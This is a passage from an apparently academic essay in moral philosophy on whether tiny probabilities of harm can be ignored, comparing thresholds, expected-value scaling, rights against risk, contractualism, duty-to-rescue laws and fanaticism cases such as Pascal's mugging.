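The middle column fits the sailor fairly well. If she values her time at $20 an hour, the half-hour detour costs her $10, so she must make it whenever the call has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being genuine. The neighbour under the balcony owes the pedestrian one cent's worth of effort, or about two seconds. He needn't spend an hour finding the homeowner, but if she is standing on her balcony he should probably call up to her. By the official value of a statistical life, the homeowner, who put the planter there, should spend up to $13.70, more than a thousand times as much as the neighbour for the same risk of death.

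Proportional scaling in dollars is only a rough guide. Losing $10 a thousand times is usually easier to bear than losing $10,000 at once, which suggests that small chances might require somewhat more than the table shows. Noticing a risk and thinking about it also takes time, and at $20 an hour, two seconds of thought uses up the whole cent. That gives people a good reason not to go looking for one-in-a-million chances to save strangers, but it doesn't excuse somebody who has already noticed one and could deal with it by saying a word.

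As with Perry's bus, a rescuer must also consider whether trying to help could do harm. Schmidtz's *Islands in a Sea of Obligation* compares a traffic accident, where you know that a victim will live only if you stop, with a letter asking for famine relief. He considers uncertainty about whether the help will do more harm than good as one obstacle to treating the two cases alike. If the neighbour prodded the planter with a broom to test it, he would probably make the pedestrian less safe.

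### What a cut-off would add

Defenders of a threshold often seem to worry that people would otherwise have to make large sacrifices for remote chances. The scaling view already prevents this when one life is at stake. Tiny chances of saving enormous numbers of people are harder, because the scaling view can then require a large sacrifice. For a single victim, adding a threshold makes a difference only when the sacrifice is small enough for the scaling view to require it. With a threshold of one in a thousand, the sailor would have no duty to pass on a doubtful call, although doing so would take her only a few seconds.

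A cut-off of one in a thousand also makes the duty change abruptly. Just above it, a rescuer must give up as much as $10, and just below it, she need not give up anything. Lowering the probability from 1.001 to 0.999 in a thousand, a drop of two in a million, therefore removes a duty worth $10. The same drop anywhere above the cut-off reduces the most she must give up by only two cents.

Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* describes a principle that makes this jump look arbitrary. The philosophers Graham Oddie and Peter Milne argued, roughly, that a 0.01 increase in an outcome's probability should matter equally to a decision whether it is from 0.1 to 0.11 or from 0.9 to 0.91. They showed that anyone who accepts this must maximise expected value. A defender of thresholds must reject their premise and explain why a change in probability matters more at the cut-off than elsewhere.

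A defender of a threshold might reply that gradual-lowering arguments prove too much. Taking one hair at a time from a man's head never seems to make him bald, yet some men are bald. So perhaps the duty fades out over a range, for example between one in 500 and one in 2,000. This avoids the sharp line that such arguments count against, but the duty still falls to zero at the bottom of the range, where the rescuer needn't make even the slightest effort to prevent a one-in-2,000 chance of somebody's death.

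The scaling view also has sharp lines, since a $10 rescue stops being compulsory when the chance of saving a life falls just below one in a thousand. But at that point the cost and the chance of saving a life are evenly balanced, so nobody loses much if the line is slightly misplaced. With a cut-off that ignores cost, the reasons for a very cheap rescue may be overwhelming on both sides of the line.

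Some philosophers reject both thresholds and scaling. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, argues against what he calls the multiplicative model, on which people decide how to act under risk by multiplying values by probabilities. He thinks this model suits consequentialists, who want to do as much good as possible, but not deontologists like himself, who see morality as primarily a set of rules about kinds of action. He holds that risk changes which actions are available. On this view, the bystander on the bridge cannot simply choose to save the man, because he does not know whether the rope will reach. He can choose to try, but that is a different act, and a duty to save does not automatically become a duty to try that is one-hundredth as strong.

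Tenenbaum agrees that probability matters, though. In one of his cases, a driver taking food to a town hit by famine could save time by cutting across farmland, where he wouldn't be able to see any children in his way. He must not do this in July, when children are on holiday, but he must do it during the harvest, when a strict rule keeps them off the land, even though he can't be certain that the fields are empty. Tenenbaum also accepts that if someone must do something because it is likely to achieve an aim, they must also do it when it is more likely to achieve that aim and all else is equal. Both a cut-off and the scaling view are consistent with this principle, so deontologists still need some other way to decide how much effort a poor chance of success deserves.

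Lazar, also a deontologist, objects to the usual argument for expected value, that it gives the best results in the long run. Deontologists think people may sometimes favour their own interests even when the overall result is worse. The $10,000 limit is such a permission, since a life is worth far more than that to the person who would lose it. According to Lazar's *Deontological Decision Theory and Agent-Centered Options* (2017), adjusting the values in the calculation is not enough to accommodate these permissions. The scaling view's proportional rule is therefore a plausible way to extend these permissions to risky cases, but not the only possible one.

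### One certain death or a thousand small risks

Many people reject the idea that a thousand one-in-a-thousand risks of death matter as much as one certain death, though this follows if each risk matters a thousandth as much as the death. In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, the philosopher Norman Daniels contrasts identified victims with statistical victims. His example of an identified victim is the girl who fell into a Texas well in 1987, whose family received $700,000 in donations. Statistical victims include the children who will fall into wells next year if the wells aren't capped better.

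Identified and statistical victims differ in several ways at once. Small and Loewenstein note in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* that identified victims come with pictures and family details, and that they are certain victims, while statistical ones are by definition only probable. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they may give more to an identified victim because they see that death as a loss to avoid and the saving of a statistical life as a gain.

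Daniels isolates the effect of probability by comparing two uses of 1,000 pills that each prevent one expected death. Alice will die unless she receives all the pills. Giving one pill each to 1,000 other people would instead protect each of them from a 0.1% risk of death. Daniels thinks Alice has the stronger claim because she is so much worse off. If the others' risks are independent, there is also about a 37% chance that none of them would die even without the pills.

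*Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks* (Kelleher 2013) connects this idea to pairwise comparison, which compares people's claims one against one instead of adding them up. This method explains why we should save one life rather than cure any number of mild headaches, but it has an awkward result in Alice's case. If the alternative to helping her were to protect a million people from a five-in-a-million risk each, the method would still favour Alice because nobody in the group has a claim nearly as strong as hers, even though about five of them would be expected to die. Daniels avoids this result by suggesting that concentrated risk may matter only for breaking ties, but Kelleher points out that Daniels doesn't explain why.

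Two other bioethicists, Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler, deny that Alice's claim is stronger, because somebody in the larger group will also die, and that person is just as real as she is. Kelleher disagrees. Suppose Alice has a 99% chance of dying, we cure somebody else's headache instead, and she happens to survive. By Brock and Wikler's reasoning she never had a claim to our help, yet we surely wronged her. So Kelleher thinks that the strength of a claim depends on the risk beforehand. Contractualists, who ask whether anyone could reasonably object to a choice, also have to decide whether it does.

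Kelleher still doesn't think we have to save Alice. He imagines two automated firing squads. One is aimed at a single prisoner and will certainly kill him. The other will kill one of 1,000 prisoners, chosen by a random number generator. There is time to stop only one squad, and Kelleher sees no reason to stop one rather than the other. He is unsure how far to trust this intuition, but the case is a good test because it removes the names, the photographs and the chance that nobody will die.

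Tony Hope's example of a rescue party, which Kelleher also discusses, shows what can go wrong when people consider only individual risks. A miner is trapped, and each rescuer is safer in a larger party. In a party of 100, each rescuer would face a one-in-1,000 risk of death, so 0.1 deaths would be expected. In a party of 100,000, each would face a one-in-10,000 risk, so about ten deaths would be expected. Kelleher objects that rescuers take on a new risk, whereas a government that pays for Alice's treatment merely fails to reduce other people's risks. This difference weakens the analogy, but it doesn't make losing ten people to save one any more sensible.

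In *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, Stefánsson argues for favouring identified victims. He suggests that a given increase in someone's chance of survival matters more morally when that chance is low to begin with, much as a pair of shoes matters more to someone who has none. He concludes that if a mine could spend the same money either rescuing a trapped miner or reducing the risk of death for 100 others by almost one percentage point each, we should rescue the trapped miner, other things being equal.

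Suppose, purely for illustration, that the moral value of a survival chance is its square root. Raising Alice's chance from zero to one is then worth 1. Raising another person's chance from 0.999 to 1 is worth about 0.0005, so doing it for 1,000 people is worth about 0.5. The formula therefore favors saving Alice, but it would favor the group if more than about 2,000 people faced the same risk. Small risks to people who are fairly safe count for about half as much as they would if value were proportional to the chance of survival, but they still count for something. A preference for identified victims can thus be reasonable without supporting a de minimis threshold.

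Rulli and Millum argue that bioethicists who favour "identifiable" victims are favouring those whose need is most noticeable, which is a fact about our psychology and not a moral reason. In 1987 a seven-year-old in Oregon, Coby Howard, died after the state's health programme refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant, and the televised case caused outrage. Yet visitors to Calcutta soon get used to malnourished children they can plainly see.

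The bioethicists in Kelleher's article agree, for different reasons, that prevention should come first when many more people would die from the small risks.

### What the law requires

Most common-law systems impose no legal duty to rescue even when the danger is certain, as with Stapleton's baby in the puddle. Lord Reid, who had heard both the cricket and the oil cases, said in 1970 that "mere accidental propinquity" does not oblige anyone to help a person in distress, though he said there may be a moral duty. Heyman describes how American judges have added exceptions and widened the special relationships that create a duty to help, but the general rule survives in both tort and criminal law.

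Other legislatures have made failure to help an offence. Article 223-6 of the French Penal Code punishes anyone who deliberately fails to help a person in peril when they could do so without risk to themselves or others, either in person or by calling for help. The maximum penalty is normally five years in prison and a €75,000 fine. French courts have required the peril to be imminent and to call for immediate action. Section 323c of the German Criminal Code punishes failure to help in accidents, common dangers and emergencies when help is necessary and the bystander can reasonably be expected to give it. The maximum prison sentence is one year. German courts define an accident as a sudden event that causes or threatens considerable danger to people or property.

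Vermont's law (title 12, section 519) applies to someone who knows that another person is "exposed to grave physical harm" and can help without facing danger or neglecting important duties to others. Nobody has to act if others are already helping, and the maximum fine is $100.

None of these laws specifies a probability. They require a serious danger that already exists, and "grave" in the Vermont statute describes how bad the harm would be, not how likely it is. The word "knows" probably excludes more of the doubtful cases. A sailor in Vermont who thought a call had a one-in-ten chance of being genuine could say that she didn't know anyone was in danger.

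The laws are less strict about whether the help would work, since they require assistance but not a successful rescue. A bystander with a short rope would therefore risk liability by not throwing it, even if it would probably miss. The neighbour who walks past the loose bracket almost certainly commits no offence under any of these laws, because a one-in-a-million chance that a planter will fall does not put a pedestrian in peril. If he saw the planter hanging by its last screw above somebody's head, he would probably have to shout a warning.

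## Whether rights and fair complaints lapse at low probability

The homeowner seems to owe the pedestrian more than the neighbour does, because the planter is hers. Many philosophers would say this is because the pedestrian has a right not to be harmed by other people. A right limits what others may do to someone even when ignoring it would produce a better result overall, so a theory of rights doesn't have to count every small chance, as an expected-value calculation does. Perhaps a one-in-a-million risk is so small that imposing it wrongs nobody.

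A right against harm does not cover risks that turn out to be harmless. Suppose somebody plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man and the chamber is empty. The man is unharmed and never finds out, yet most people would think the gunman violated his rights. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), David McCarthy therefore defends what he calls the Risk Thesis, that each of us has a right that others not impose risks of harm on us.

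If that right were absolute, it would forbid almost everything. McCarthy imagines driving in the country every Sunday for pleasure, which imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on Jones, who lives by the road. Martin Smith's *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024) gives the example of making toast, which exposes the neighbours to a smaller risk of dying in a fire, perhaps one in billions. Jones can't forbid the drive, and nobody needs the neighbours' permission to make toast. The obvious remedy is to limit the right to risks above a certain level, which McCarthy calls the High-Risk Thesis. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested this and then rejected it.

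### A bomb set off for thrills

Adler tests the threshold by imagining a bomb that has a one-in-ten-million chance of exploding. Someone triggers it next to you for thrills, and it explodes and kills you. The risk was a tenth of the risk that the Sunday driver imposes on Jones, so any threshold high enough to permit the drive also permits triggering the bomb, even though the bomber has surely wronged you.

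A defender of the threshold could apply it only to risks that people don't intend, because deliberately endangering someone has no benefits, whereas driving does. Adler replies that this is a reason to look at benefits rather than probabilities. He imagines a chemical that is harmless except to people with a very rare mutation, whom it kills early. One form greatly improves their health while they live, and the other does them no good. A polluter releases the useless form and somebody dies. Because the probability of death was below the threshold, the threshold view implies that the polluter did nothing wrong, whichever form he released.

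Another weak defence of the threshold is that nobody could ever prove that a tiny risk caused a particular death. Proof matters mainly to courts, which act after a death, and much less to regulators trying to prevent one. How hard causation is to prove also has little to do with the size of the risk. An improbable death may leave clear evidence of its cause, while nobody can tell which cancers resulted from an exposure that raised a person's risk from 20% to 30%.

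Another defence appeals to reciprocity. Drivers all endanger one another to about the same degree, so perhaps each accepts that level of risk in return for imposing it, and only a driver who exceeds it wrongs anybody. Adler replies that being able to drive compensates me for the danger I face, and the danger to other people does not. Equal risks would not make a useless practice fair, and if a practice were useful enough, I might have no complaint about bearing somewhat more risk than everyone else.

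### A right that benefits can override

McCarthy holds that people have a right against every risk, however small, but that this right is not absolute. If you are away on holiday and I need a little of a drug you own to save my life, I may take it, but I will owe you compensation. I couldn't take it for a small pleasure, or if you needed it to survive. In general, an act that infringes a right is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person whose right it is. The burden of a risk is the harm multiplied by its probability, so a small risk needs only a small justification. A person should normally seek consent first, but not when that would be unduly difficult, as it would be for a driver who had to ask everyone along the road.

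In Adler's example, a polluting process is expected to kill ten more people a year than a cleaner one, and it saves $70 million a year. Adler values a life at $6 million. Let *m* be the factor by which benefits must exceed the expected harm.

| Version of the plant | Highest individual risk | Expected deaths a year | Cost of the deaths | Savings | Savings divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
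| Original | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | $60 million | $70 million | 1.17 |
| Risk cut a hundredfold | 1 in a million | 0.1 | $0.6 million | $70 million | 117 |
| Risk and savings both cut a hundredfold | 1 in a million | 0.1 | $0.6 million | $0.7 million | 1.17 |

The savings from the original plant exceed the cost of the deaths, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would permit it. Adler thinks that anyone who believes in rights must set *m* well above 1.17, and a value that high forbids the plant. Cutting only the risk probably makes the process permissible. If the savings are also cut by the same proportion, the process becomes wrong again, even though nobody's risk exceeds one in a million.

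The factor *m* plays the same role as the weight *k* in the gross disproportion test from *Edwards*. The homeowner's hour is worth $20, roughly 1.5 times the risk to the pedestrian, valued at about $13.70, so she may leave the bracket loose under the Hand formula but not if *m* is two. Accounting for rights in this way makes her duty stricter at a probability of one in a million, whereas a de minimis threshold would remove it.

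McCarthy also gives an example in which a risk is spread over many people. Smith (a character, not the philosopher) wants to dump a noxious chemical. Dumping it in a pond would expose his neighbour Bloggs to a one-in-100,000 risk of death. Dumping it in a river would expose a million people to a one-in-a-million risk each. If the threshold lies between those two figures, dumping in the pond violates a right and dumping in the river violates none. But the expected number of deaths is 0.00001 for the pond and one for the river, so if dumping in the pond is forbidden, it would be very odd to permit dumping in the river. McCarthy can say that dumping in the river infringes a million small rights, which together form a stronger objection. He admits that philosophers don't have a good theory of how rights add up.

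### Trivial rights

One objection to McCarthy is that his right is too easily outweighed. If making toast infringes the neighbours' rights, then a slice of toast can justify infringing a right. The philosopher Smith suggests that rights should at least not give way to other people's small pleasures. McCarthy doubts this objection has much force. He thinks we take many small risks to large numbers of people too lightly, and that trivial infringements seem strange only because we still half believe that rights are absolute.

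Smith has a stronger objection. Suppose there is one bullet in 100,000 revolvers, and a man picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at his neighbour's head because he enjoys it. Anyone may use force to stop him, but nobody may use force to stop him making toast, even if both acts carry the same risk and give him the same pleasure. McCarthy explains such differences by intention, since endangering the victim is the point of Russian roulette but only a side effect of driving. Smith responds by changing the motive. The man's toaster is broken, and somebody offers him a slice of toast if he fires at his neighbour. He wants only the toast, not to endanger anyone, but his act is hardly any better.

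Smith keeps a threshold but applies it to normic risk instead of probability. Normic risk depends on how abnormal the harm would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need. If the gun goes off, it needs no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. If making toast starts a fire that kills a neighbour, we would want to know about the wiring, what caught fire and why nobody raised the alarm. On this measure, the roulette is high-risk with any number of revolvers and the toast is low-risk.

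This resembles the distinction in negligence law between real and far-fetched risks. It would probably protect the pedestrian, since a planter falling from a loose bracket needs little explanation. But a person forced to choose between living next to the toaster and being the target of a shot from a trillion revolvers should choose the revolvers. Smith accepts that probability is also a legitimate measure of risk, and suggests that people might have rights against both kinds of high risk. He also notes that the result can depend on how we describe the act, since "making toast" is a low normic risk but "making toast with a frayed cord" may not be.

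### Two permissible shots

Some philosophers think that certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences, and use a probability threshold to decide when an uncertain case falls under the ban. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a different problem for this view in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. We don't know whether he is doing it on purpose.

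Suppose that shooting an innocent skier is absolutely forbidden, but that we may shoot if the chance of his innocence is below 5%. Now suppose there are two skiers on different slopes, each threatening ten people and each with an independent 4% chance of being innocent. We may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − 0.96² = 7.84%,

so we may not shoot both. Each shot is permissible whether or not we fire the other, and yet the pair is forbidden.

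Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, thinks this violates an obvious principle, that "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". He applies the problem to criminal courts, using Elizabeth Anscombe's view that knowingly punishing an innocent person is always wrong. If each conviction is 99% certain, a court that convicts 1,000 people will punish about ten innocent people on average, and almost certainly at least one. An absolutist who demanded complete certainty of guilt could never punish anyone, while one who applied the ban only when innocence was certain would almost never apply it. Huemer argues that a probability threshold is the natural compromise, but that it leads to contradictions like the one about the skiers.

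Small risks add up in the same way. A driver's daily trip with a one-in-ten-million chance of killing somebody is well below a threshold of one in a million. Ten such trips reach the threshold, and forty years of them carry a risk of about one in 700.

The most direct reply is Aboodi, Borer and Enoch's *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, which argues that moral constraints protect individual people, not sums of people. Each skier can object only to the chance that we are shooting him wrongly, which is 4% however many others we shoot, so no one can complain about the combined 7.84% chance.

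This reply works for the skiers and perhaps for the courts. It doesn't help when the same person bears every risk, as Jones does if the same driver passes his house each week. A defender could apply the threshold to the total risk that the driver ever imposes on Jones, but then whether next Sunday's drive is permissible depends on how many drives came before it. The reply also makes the river case worse, since each person downstream can complain only about a one-in-a-million risk.

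In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to show that a threshold need not be arbitrary. You have tickets to a big game but may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house at the same time. Suppose that keeping a promise is better than anything else you could do, that breaking one is worse than anything else, and that if you made no promise, the game is better than painting. Let *p* be the probability that you promised. Painting has probability *p* of the best result, keeping a promise, and the game has no chance of it. The probability of doing at least as well as going to the game without breaking a promise is *p* if you paint and 1 − *p* if you go. Only the game can lead to the worst result, breaking a promise. So once *p* reaches one half, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some. Nobody who prefers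 better results then has a reason to choose the game.

The argument gives a principled basis for a threshold of 50%, but nobody would call a 40% chance of breaking a promise de minimis. Tarsney also offers a solution to the problem of pairs, but describes it as intuitively imperfect.

McCarthy's right avoids the problem because it isn't absolute. If each of two acts has benefits greater than *m* times its expected harm, and neither act affects the other's results, then their combined benefits are also greater than *m* times their combined expected harm, so doing both is permissible.

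### A complaint before the event or after it

Contractualism, the second family of theories, is based on what people could reasonably object to. On T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right if it can be justified to everyone, meaning that it follows a principle no individual can reasonably reject. Only individuals have complaints, and these do not add up across people, so contractualists settle conflicts by pairwise comparison, the method that favoured Alice over any number of people at small risk.

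Not every social contract theory has this structure. John Rawls's contractors choose the arrangement whose worst outcome is least bad. Adler points out that this is the opposite of ignoring small probabilities, because they consider every outcome that has any chance of happening. They would even be indifferent between a 1% and a 51% chance of an early, painful death if that was the worst outcome either way.

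Contractualists who follow Scanlon need to decide whether a person's complaint about a risk of harm is as strong as a complaint about the harm itself. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) illustrates the choice with an example from Johann Frick, in which a virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of three vaccines. Rüger scores a child's life from 0 for death to 10 for full health, and supposes that life with one paralysed leg scores 8. The table gives the strongest complaint that any child has against each vaccine, measured against full health.

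| Vaccine | What happens | Strongest complaint beforehand (ex ante) | Strongest complaint afterwards (ex post) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysing | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | 2 | 2 |
| Risky | Each child has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of dying and is otherwise unharmed | 0.01 | 10 |
| Selective | 1,000 children, whom we can already identify, will die, and the rest are unharmed | 10 | 10 |

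An ex ante complaint is an objection to the risk itself, so it shrinks as the probability falls, while an ex post complaint is an objection to the harm that actually happens. With a million children, it is practically certain that the risky vaccine will leave some child dead, and that child will have the strongest possible complaint.

Frick judges by ex ante complaints and chooses the risky vaccine. His main argument considers one child at a time. If Ann were the only child, the paralysing vaccine would give her a score of 8 and the risky one an expected score of 9.99, so anyone who cared about her would choose the risky one. The same is true of every other child, so choosing the paralysing vaccine to avoid about 1,000 deaths would go against each child's interests at the time of the choice.

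Rüger finds the argument seductive but rejects it because of what it implies in another case. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, and you must choose which boxes he shoots at. If he shoots at 25 boxes of heavy glass, the people inside will be permanently disfigured and their scores will fall from 10 to 9.5. If he shoots at the last box, which is ordinary glass, he will kill the person inside. Contractualists agree that if you can see that Zeta is in the last box, you must protect her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in it. Each hostage's expected score is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the last box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on Frick's view you should have him kill one person to spare 25 others a fairly minor injury. Rüger thinks that making the boxes opaque can't change what you should do, and that letting the number of injured people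 decide is the kind of adding up that contractualists set out to avoid.

He is right that the result is uncomfortable, though anybody who drives to the shops accepts a small chance of death for a small gain. The ex post view is not clearly better. Taken strictly, it would forbid almost any large-scale activity, such as flying, because somebody will eventually die and nobody gains as much from a flight as the victim loses.

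### Threshold verdicts without a threshold

On Frick's contractualist view, no probability is too low to count. Even a one-in-a-billion risk gives someone a complaint, though a tiny one. But different people's complaints can't be added together, so any larger complaint on the other side outweighs a small one, however many people share it.

Suppose repairing the planter takes half an hour, which costs the homeowner $10 of her time. On the quiet street, one person bears the whole one-in-a-million risk, so that person's complaint is worth $13.70 and the homeowner must make the repair. On the busy street, a thousand people share the risk equally, so the strongest complaint is worth 1.4 cents. She needn't make the repair there even if it takes ten seconds, because that costs her about six cents.

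Judged by individual complaints, a half-hour repair is optional when each person's risk is below about one in 1.4 million, and a ten-second repair is optional below about one in 250 million. This cutoff resembles a de minimis threshold, but it varies with the burden of the precaution, and nobody has to choose a figure for it.

Contractualists can soften this result, because Scanlon's test applies to principles and not to single acts. If people walk under a thousand such balconies, a principle requiring every owner to spend ten seconds on the bracket would cost each owner six cents and remove a one-in-a-million risk from each pedestrian. The pedestrian's complaint against having no such principle easily outweighs the owner's complaint against having it. This reply works only if the danger is common, because a unique danger that poses a tiny risk to each person doesn't add up to a larger risk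 for anyone, however many people it threatens.

Frick accepts that the ban on adding complaints can go too far. In his mining case, Jones will die unless we spend money that could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other workers from 3% to 1%. Frick would save Jones, because no other worker would gain more than a two-point reduction in risk. With 1,000 workers, we would expect twenty more deaths if we saved him, and Frick thinks that beyond some number we should let Jones die. He justifies this by appealing to a separate concern for people's total well-being. Rüger calls this appeal ad hoc and adds that supporters of ex post complaints could make it too.

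Rüger also doesn't think that an ex post contractualist has to treat the two expected deaths as certain. Without the safety work, the chance that at least two of the 100 workers would die is only about 60%, and he would weigh Jones's complaint against that likelihood. His version still discounts for low probability, but it uses the probability that somebody dies, which is the same on the busy street as on the quiet one.

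S. D. John finds a similar conflict in public health between saving the greatest number and saving those most at risk. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (2014), he argues that ex ante contractualism captures our intuitions in many such cases but probably not all. Frick's argument about single children also doesn't apply when some people bear more of the risk than others. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* discusses everyday activities that distribute risk unequally in this way.

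### Counting claims that are close enough

Alex Voorhoeve and other philosophers defend versions of partial aggregation, the view that smaller claims count together against a larger one only if each is close enough to it in strength. Suppose that to count, a claim must be at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. A mild headache is far less than a tenth as bad as death, so preventing any number of headaches would not outweigh saving a life. On Rüger's scale, a paralysed leg is a fifth as bad as death, so preventing six such injuries would outweigh saving one life.

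Risk complicates the view because we can discount claims for probability either before or after asking whether they are close enough in strength to the competing claim. If we discount first, each of Frick's workers has a claim a fiftieth as strong as Jones's, so no number of workers could outweigh him. The cut-off of one tenth then acts as a probability threshold of 10%, but only against somebody who faces certain death. Much smaller risks count against a smaller burden. On the busy street, each pedestrian's claim is worth about a quarter of the homeowner's ten seconds, so the thousand claims count and together require the repair. If the repair takes half an hour, each claim is only about 1/730 of the burden, far below the cut-off, so the homeowner may leave the bracket as it is.

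The cut-off also means that a small difference in risk reduction can reverse what we must do. If the money could reduce each of 100 workers' risk of death by eleven percentage points, their claims would count, and saving eleven lives in expectation would outweigh saving Jones. If it could reduce the risk by only nine points, their claims would not count, and we would have to save Jones, although nine of the workers would be expected to die as a result.

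The problem of the skiers also returns, because whether we should rescue trapped miners can depend on whether we make one decision or two. Suppose Jones and Brown are both trapped, and the cost of each rescue would instead pay for a safety measure that cuts the same 100 workers' risk by nine percentage points. If we decide one case at a time, each reduction is too small to count, so we should rescue Jones and then Brown. If we decide both together, the two measures cut each worker's risk by eighteen points, which is enough to count, and eighteen expected lives outweigh two.

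If we instead compare the harms first and discount for improbability afterwards, the death of a future worker is as bad as the death of Jones. The workers' claims then count at any probability, and two expected deaths outweigh one. This removes the threshold on risks of death, but it causes a problem for small benefits. Suppose a billion people have a headache, and a pill that cures it has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing each person who takes it. Most of them would gladly take it, but if they all do, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will die, and a headache is too small a harm to count against a death. Unless we also discount the death heavily, we would have to withhold the pill.

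## Rules that treat small probabilities as zero

Many people who would take the headache pill would say that they don't count a one-in-a-billion chance of dying. In decision theory, the study of how rational people choose when results are uncertain, some philosophers defend a rule called probability discounting, which would justify this. Under the rule, a person may set any sufficiently small probability to zero, then calculate expected value as usual. If the rule is correct, duties may not need a threshold of their own, because a chance that a rational person may treat as zero could hardly oblige the homeowner to tighten her bracket, or the neighbour to call up to her balcony.

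### Bernoulli's game and Buffon's line

The rule began as an answer to a puzzle about a coin game. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chance that the first heads comes on flip *n* is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is then $2ⁿ, so each possible length of the game adds

1/2ⁿ × $2ⁿ = $1

to the expected value. The game can go on for any number of flips, so the expected winnings are infinite, and someone who maximised them would pay any price to play.

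*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) traces the puzzle now known as the St Petersburg game to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed a version in 1713 and thought that nobody sensible would pay even 20 coins to play. His cousin Daniel Bernoulli replied that extra money matters less to people the more they have, which makes the game's value finite. But the puzzle returns if the prize is something that may not lose value in this way, such as days of life. Nicolaus's more drastic answer was that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls".

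A rule that treats small probabilities as zero needs a threshold. The French naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, his figure for the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within 24 hours, which reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose one in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's chance of dying in a day and a 37-year-old's. Bradley Monton, a philosopher who revived the rule in 2019, ignores the chance of a fair coin landing tails 50 times in a row, which puts his threshold at about one in 2 quadrillion. If we drop every length of game less probable than the threshold, the St Petersburg game is worth about $13 to Buffon, $17 to Condorcet and $50 to Monton, so only Monton would pay more than Bernoulli's 20 coins.

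Buffon's argument has the same two weaknesses as the loose bracket example. A 56-year-old may ignore his chance of dying today only because he can do little to reduce it in a day. The threshold also depends on the period Buffon chose, since the same death rate over a week would have given about one in 1,400.

### Muggers and devils

Modern philosophers have a broader worry than the coin game. Fanaticism is the view that any sure good is worse than a tiny probability of some sufficiently large good. Expected value leads straight to it if value has no ceiling. A probability *p* of a good worth *U* beats a certain good worth *u* whenever

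*U* > *u* / *p*,

and however small *p* is, some *U* is large enough.

The best-known example is Pascal's mugging, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009. In Martin Smith's version, a stranger demands your wallet and says that if you refuse he will order a nuclear strike that will kill billions of people. You don't believe him, but you can't rule it out. Suppose the wallet is worth $200, the strike would kill all eight billion people on Earth, and there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth. Keeping the wallet then leads to eight expected deaths, a loss of about $110 million at the official value of a statistical life. By this calculation, you should hand it over unless the probability is below about one in 550 trillion. If it is, the stranger can threaten something worse.

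Buffon's threshold lets you keep the wallet, but Monton's makes no difference here. His threshold is one in 2 quadrillion, and under the ordinary calculation you can already ignore the threat at any probability below one in 550 trillion. Monton's threshold matters only when the stakes are larger, as in Bostrom's original case, where the mugger promises a thousand quadrillion happy days.

Another response to the mugger needs no threshold. Kosonen cites Baumann's argument that the more a mugger promises, the less we should believe him. If the probability falls faster than the stakes rise, a bigger promise has a lower expected value. This seems a good answer to strangers who make up numbers, but it doesn't help when the large stakes don't depend on a stranger's word.

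Fanaticism is also harder to reject than the mugging suggests. Kosonen describes a case from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas in which you have one year to live and the devil offers you ten years instead, with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps making offers that multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks like an improvement. After 50,000 of them you have about one chance in 5 × 10²¹ of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and you will almost certainly die soon. Anyone who thinks it is a mistake to end up there has to refuse one of the trades, or deny that a chain of improvements is an improvement overall.

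Under Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000, you would stop after about 9,200 trades, because the next would take your chance of the longer life below the threshold. By then you would have a 99.99% chance of dying shortly. To keep an even chance of the longer life, you would have to stop after about 690 trades, which requires a threshold of 50%. A de minimis threshold therefore limits fanaticism without making anyone cautious.

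The usual defence of expected value is that maximising it gives the best results over many choices. Kosonen replies with a story in which Satan offers humanity the same biased coin flip every fifty years for a billion years. Heads brings bliss on an unimaginable number of planets, and tails brings everyone fifty years of agony. The chance of ever getting heads is one in a googolplex (a one followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), but the prize is so large that accepting always has the higher expected value. In this case the long run counts against maximising expected value, because people who accepted every time would almost certainly suffer for a billion years.

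According to Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), Monton defends discounting largely as a way to avoid results like these. Monton thinks there is no objectively correct threshold and that each person sets their own. That is plausible for choices about one's own life. As Kosonen notes, it is less plausible for ethical judgments about which prospects are better. It would be even less plausible for duties, because the pedestrian's protection shouldn't depend on the threshold the homeowner happens to choose.

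In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk argues for a form of fanaticism limited to rescue cases. He holds that his argument is compatible with some kinds of probability discounting, and suggests why people might often be right to hesitate over fanatical conclusions even if fanaticism is true.

### One ticket, three rules

The rule "treat small probabilities as zero" is unusable until it specifies what the probabilities are probabilities of. Suppose a machine draws one of 1,000 numbered balls. For one ticket holder, 500 balls pay nothing, 488 pay $10, six pay $1,000 and six pay $1,001. The ticket's expected value is $16.89. Let the threshold *t* be 1%, which is far higher than anyone proposes but keeps the arithmetic simple.

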